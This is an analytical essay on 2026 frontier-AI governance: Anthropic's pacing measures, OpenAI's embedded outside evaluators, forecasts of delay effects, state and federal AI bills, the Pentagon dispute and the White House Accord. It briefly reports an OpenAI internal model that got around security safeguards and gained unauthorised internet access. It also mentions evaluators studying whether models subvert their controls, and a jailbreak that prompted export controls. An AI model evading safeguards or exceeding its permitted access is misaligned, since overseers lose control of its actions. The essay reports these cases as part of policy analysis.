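In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, but it creates a problem for any pacing agreement. The evidence that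 would best convince a rival may also help that rival catch up, and if it is withheld, competitors have to rely on METR's word.

OpenAI named four outside assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments differ a good deal:

- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
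- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work.

This falls well short of the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose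 that OpenAI refused.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). But according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

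OpenAI's programme for outside evaluators is the best evidence that the campaign changed what a rival did. Altman publicly took up Amodei's idea, and two months later OpenAI had signed agreements to bring in outside evaluators. But OpenAI had already worked with METR and Apollo, so some outside testing would have continued anyway. When OpenAI announced the programme, it cited its commitments under the White House Accord, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside evaluators, and did not mention Altman's September promise. Anthropic can plausibly claim credit for part of the programme, perhaps for getting evaluators inside the company sooner, but it did not get OpenAI to match Anthropic's own offer.

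### Who slowed down?

In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Nothing suggests that Anthropic's request caused the pause, though the request may have made it easier to defend.

Google's releases, meanwhile, showed no sign that Hassabis's endorsement had changed the company's plans. Gemini 4 Carbon went to selected users in late October, and Gemini 4 Neon followed three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis. Releases are an imperfect measure, since a company can slow its research while still shipping models it has already trained. Little is publicly known about what SpaceXAI did after Musk's endorsement. He had promised nothing specific, so it would be hard to say whether he had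 followed through.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pretraining of its own next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

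This partly answers Sacks, because Anthropic acted without a law and without waiting for its rivals, almost four weeks after the elections. It also went further than its scaling policy required, since that policy contains no promise to delay in a close race.

Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards what he wants Congress to require. In his second essay, he proposed legislation covering risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, the pace of frontier development and a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with no human involvement or understanding. The speed limit would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic's voluntary wait is a sixth to a quarter as long.

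Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted the labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold.

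OpenAI suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options, so lower is better. The score is convenient because it changes smoothly as models improve, but it does not directly measure whether a model is dangerous or people can control it. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

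OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea and published the company's perplexity scores a week earlier, so this may not have been a reply to Anthropic, despite the timing. Amodei's waiting period restricts how soon a company can use a new model for research, whereas OpenAI's proposal restricts how capable the model can be.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) gives the median estimates, which come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

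| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other AI research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | The wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-to-90-day wait | It starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones |

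Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. The last estimate is generous to Amodei's proposal, which would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities.

A six-week delay in training slows progress by only a few days because most of the work continues. Researchers can still run experiments, improve their methods and use existing models, and pretraining can use whatever they learn before it begins. The company mainly loses the extra help that the new model would have given to research during the delay. If, as a hypothetical figure, the new model would have made research 6% faster, getting it 42 days late would set progress back by about 2.5 days.

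A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. Every time the company builds a better research assistant, it has to keep using the old one for a while. As progress speeds up, the same wait also sets the company back more, because the gap between the old model and the new one is larger. This is probably why the estimated delay grows between the first milestone and the second.

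Under the six-week delay in the first row, Anthropic keeps its researchers, computers and customers, and its rivals still have to compete with it. The row therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's presence at the frontier has little effect on the speed of AI. If Anthropic left the field, its rivals might feel less pressure to hurry, but they could also take over its staff and computing power. The forecasters did not estimate either effect here.

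### Pacing or pausing

Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise. In a statement quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), Anthropic also argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

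In his September essay, Amodei also wrote that if democracies slowed down on their own by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

The AI Futures Project draws a different conclusion from that limit. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead, so it probably requires a deal with China. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

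Much of the dispute therefore depends on how long it will take to learn to align superintelligent AI. If a year or two of extra work would solve most of the problem, a modest slowdown that fits within the US lead could be enough, and pausing would risk that lead for little gain. If it takes many years, such a slowdown would leave most of the problem unsolved. Lifland does not think a year or two is enough to solve alignment with high confidence, even with AI helping on safety research.

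Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training or deployment when a model poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but expects the government's judgments to be contested, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He sees more promise in capping the computing power companies use for AI research. A cap would require less agreement about whether a particular model is dangerous, but it would slow careful labs as well as careless ones.

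Amodei's plan would be easier for the US industry to accept, since companies could keep training and selling better models. But either plan would eventually need cooperation from China, where Anthropic has no obvious leverage. Rival labs in San Francisco can lose recruits and customers to Anthropic if they look careless, but the Chinese government has much less reason to care about that.

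## Influence over governments: Anthropic in state, federal and military disputes

Anthropic has more ways to influence American governments than China's. It can propose amendments, fund campaigns and negotiate over the models that federal agencies buy. Since 2024 it has had more success with state legislators than with the White House or the Pentagon.

### State laws on AI safety

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety plans and could have been liable for catastrophic harm. The early version would also have created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue over poor precautions before anyone was hurt. Anthropic said in July that it would support the bill only if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies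 whose carelessness led to a catastrophe rather than police their precautions in advance.

Wiener dropped the agency in August, narrowed the power to sue before harm occurred, and said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though Anthropic wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it targeted models based on their size and cost, regardless of what people used them for.

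Anthropic clearly influenced the bill, but mainly by weakening it. Some safety campaigners complained that it had used its reputation to water down the bill and then given only lukewarm support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei replies that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. He says Anthropic learned from its own scaling policy that when requirements are fixed, 95% of the compliance effort can go to things that turn out to matter very little. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules but a weaker reason to stop the state from suing a negligent company before a disaster, although judging negligence in advance also requires some knowledge of the risks.

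In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amodei opposed it in the *New York Times* and proposed a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Anthropic wanted this result, but so did 40 state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors, who had more influence over senators. Anthropic's distinctive contribution was to undercut the claim that serious AI companies couldn't operate under state laws.

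Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on a report by experts Newsom convened after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, just after legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits, and Newsom signed it three weeks later. The law adds little for companies that already had policies like Anthropic's, though it makes those policies harder to abandon. A frontier lab's endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, but his own experts had already recommended much of the bill's contents. Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

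### Campaign money and a leaked bill

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. By then Leading the Future, a rival political network whose funders include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had raised about $125 million. Anthropic's commercial success paid for its gift, consistent with the seat-at-the-table argument, but profits from the same industry were also funding a much larger opposing campaign.

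Anthropic's demands also grew. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that frontier models should be tested in a similar way to aircraft. He proposed requiring outside testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model if the tests found unacceptable risks. Amodei promised substantial money to promote the plan.

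A draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices leaked in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things it wanted. He said some ideas, such as those on pacing, were too new to have been worked out as law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it will settle for.

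Anthropic did not simply reverse its position. In 2025 it had objected to a ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them, and the new draft contained one. But Mowshowitz's point about bargaining is sound, because if the lab best known for safety opens with a compromise, legislators who want stricter rules will find it harder to present them as reasonable.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

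Anthropic had more to bargain with at the Pentagon, which was already a customer. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and a two-year agreement signed in July 2025 was worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

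The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Amodei told officials that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic's limits on these two uses were only contract terms. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military was using Claude.

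At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

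Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day his chief negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

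OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted all lawful uses but said its contract protected against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. After a public backlash, it tightened the wording on surveillance. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Even so, Anthropic's refusal had drawn attention to OpenAI's terms and may have improved them slightly.

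### Why the court saw influence as a risk

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no fair chance to respond first. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. The Pentagon's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only the claim that officials couldn't trust Anthropic.

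On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do its job. The majority held that the law can apply to a supplier without bad motives, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

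Lin stressed that the Pentagon tests every new version of a model before installing it, and that Anthropic can't alter or shut down the model after that. The appeals judges focused on future versions. They reasoned that the military will need newer models, that Anthropic's training will shape how those models behave, and that Anthropic might train them to refuse tasks the Pentagon considers lawful and necessary. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI.

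Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Commanders need to know whether a model will work, but the Pentagon could have met that need by choosing another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do.

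The outcome is still mixed. The appeals ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, while Lin's ruling blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors (Reuters, *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

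The decision is a problem for the theory that being indispensable gives a lab leverage. A lab makes its models safer by controlling how they behave, and the appeals court treated that control as a reason to exclude the lab. Every developer has this control, but Anthropic had openly refused to let the customer decide how to use the model. Hegseth's two threats also left the company little room to negotiate. He could expel Anthropic if the Pentagon could replace Claude, and otherwise he could try to compel the company to supply it.

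Better models did help Anthropic keep its access to other parts of the government. In April it announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed it with senior White House officials. News outlets reported at the time that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it. But there is no sign that this softened the Pentagon's position on the two limits. Commercial success probably helped Anthropic more, by letting it refuse the Pentagon's demands. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, a loss that a lab dependent on military contracts could hardly have survived.

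### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who had just ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

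1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

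The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it created no new legal requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Accord is much weaker than the federal law Amodei had proposed.

| | Amodei's proposal | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
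| Legal force | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Outside checks | Test the model for four specific dangers | Assess the company's own controls |
| Power to stop a release | Government may block it | None for the government |
| After a safety incident | Company must report it promptly | Company fixes the problem under board oversight |

The Accord also sets no limit on the pace of development, though Amodei had called for one 17 days earlier. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who had dared the labs to pace themselves without government, praised them for "accepting responsibility". Basu treats the Accord as the government's response to a run of alarming safety failures, which gave Trump a reason to act regardless of what Amodei wrote.

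Amodei was invited despite suing the administration, which is good evidence for the theory that frontier companies get a seat at the table. But Zuckerberg, who had rejected a coordinated slowdown, was invited too, and the terms were closer to what Sacks wanted. Anthropic can claim the outside evaluators as a partial success. OpenAI later cited the Accord when it brought in evaluators of its own.

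### Who holds power as AGI nears?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI companies would not control AGI development for long. He expected superintelligence to decide which country was militarily dominant, and thought start-ups couldn't protect its secrets from Chinese spies. Once officials understood this, he argued, they wouldn't leave such a weapon in private hands. He predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps run through contracts like those with big defence firms. A safety-focused lab would then lose most of its independence just when it hoped to use that independence. It would influence the project mainly through the methods it had developed and the staff who joined.

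Amodei's "entente" strategy, from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), also centres on national power but keeps companies involved for longer. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to adversaries and use its lead to build military strength. It would then share AI's benefits with countries that accepted its terms. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that members must reject AI-powered repression. He would ban fully autonomous weapons at home and stop the government from buying Americans' data in bulk for surveillance.

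The plan depends on keeping chips from China. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei argued that falling AI costs made it more important to keep large numbers of chips from a rival. Some people had concluded that export controls had failed after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in early 2025. The cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, Amodei said, but companies were responding by spending more, because more chips still produced a better model. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China despite Anthropic's advocacy.

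The events of 2026 support Aschenbrenner's view that the state can overrule a lab. Besides the Pentagon's threats, the administration put export controls on Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June, and the company shut off access to both. According to Masnick (2026), a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, alerted the government. Anthropic was releasing new models again by the autumn.

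But the government has not taken over development. It excluded Claude from one department while others tried Mythos, and in September it told the companies to police themselves. Officials have used their power to remove particular obstacles, and there is little sign of the single, security-minded project that Aschenbrenner foresaw. That could change quickly if officials came to see AGI as imminent.

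These events count more heavily against the entente strategy. It relies on democratic governments to use a lead in AI responsibly, but the most important of them, the United States, did not want its contract to prohibit two uses that Amodei considers dangerous to democracy. Helping the United States win the AI race would strengthen the same officials who tried to punish his company. Amodei could answer that Anthropic was able to sue its government, publish its objections and win in one court, which would be almost unthinkable in China. He also writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI and that each needs checks. Anthropic is trying to be a check on the government, but the courts have had more effect than its market position.

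### Regulatory capture and the policy agenda

Critics who want faster AI development say Anthropic's safety campaign is really a bid for regulatory capture. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument in 2023, comparing AI executives to the bootleggers who profited when sincere moral campaigners won Prohibition. Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser. A month later Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said Anthropic was frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

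Amodei replied to Sacks that Anthropic had supported exemptions for smaller companies. SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens Anthropic and spares most start-ups. The Pentagon dispute was also unlikely to win Anthropic favours from the government. But these points don't fully answer the open-source advocates. A company that sells access to its model can withdraw it if a regulator objects, while a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them. Mandatory testing before release would therefore burden open models more, even if no one intended to harm them. Tighter chip controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

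A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it, so knowing its motives doesn't help much in judging the rule. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety frees it to pursue its business interests so aggressively. It makes more sense to judge each proposal by whom it burdens and whether people with nothing to gain also support it.

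AI ethics scholars Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors made a different complaint in 2023, that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts from harms companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. On this view, the labs gain influence by deciding which problems count as AI policy, even if they never weaken a bill. Some evidence supports this concern. In interviews for a 2024 study by Kevin Wei and colleagues, 15 of 17 AI policy experts named agenda-setting as a way companies shape regulation, and fewer named direct advocacy.

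Anthropic's fight over surveillance concerned a use of AI that many of these scholars also oppose, and Amodei's proposals cover job losses and data brokers as well as catastrophe. But his plan for mandatory testing covers only four dangers, which do not include discrimination, labour conditions or the use of people's data. Anthropic's draft bill based on his proposals went to Congress members' offices before the public saw it.
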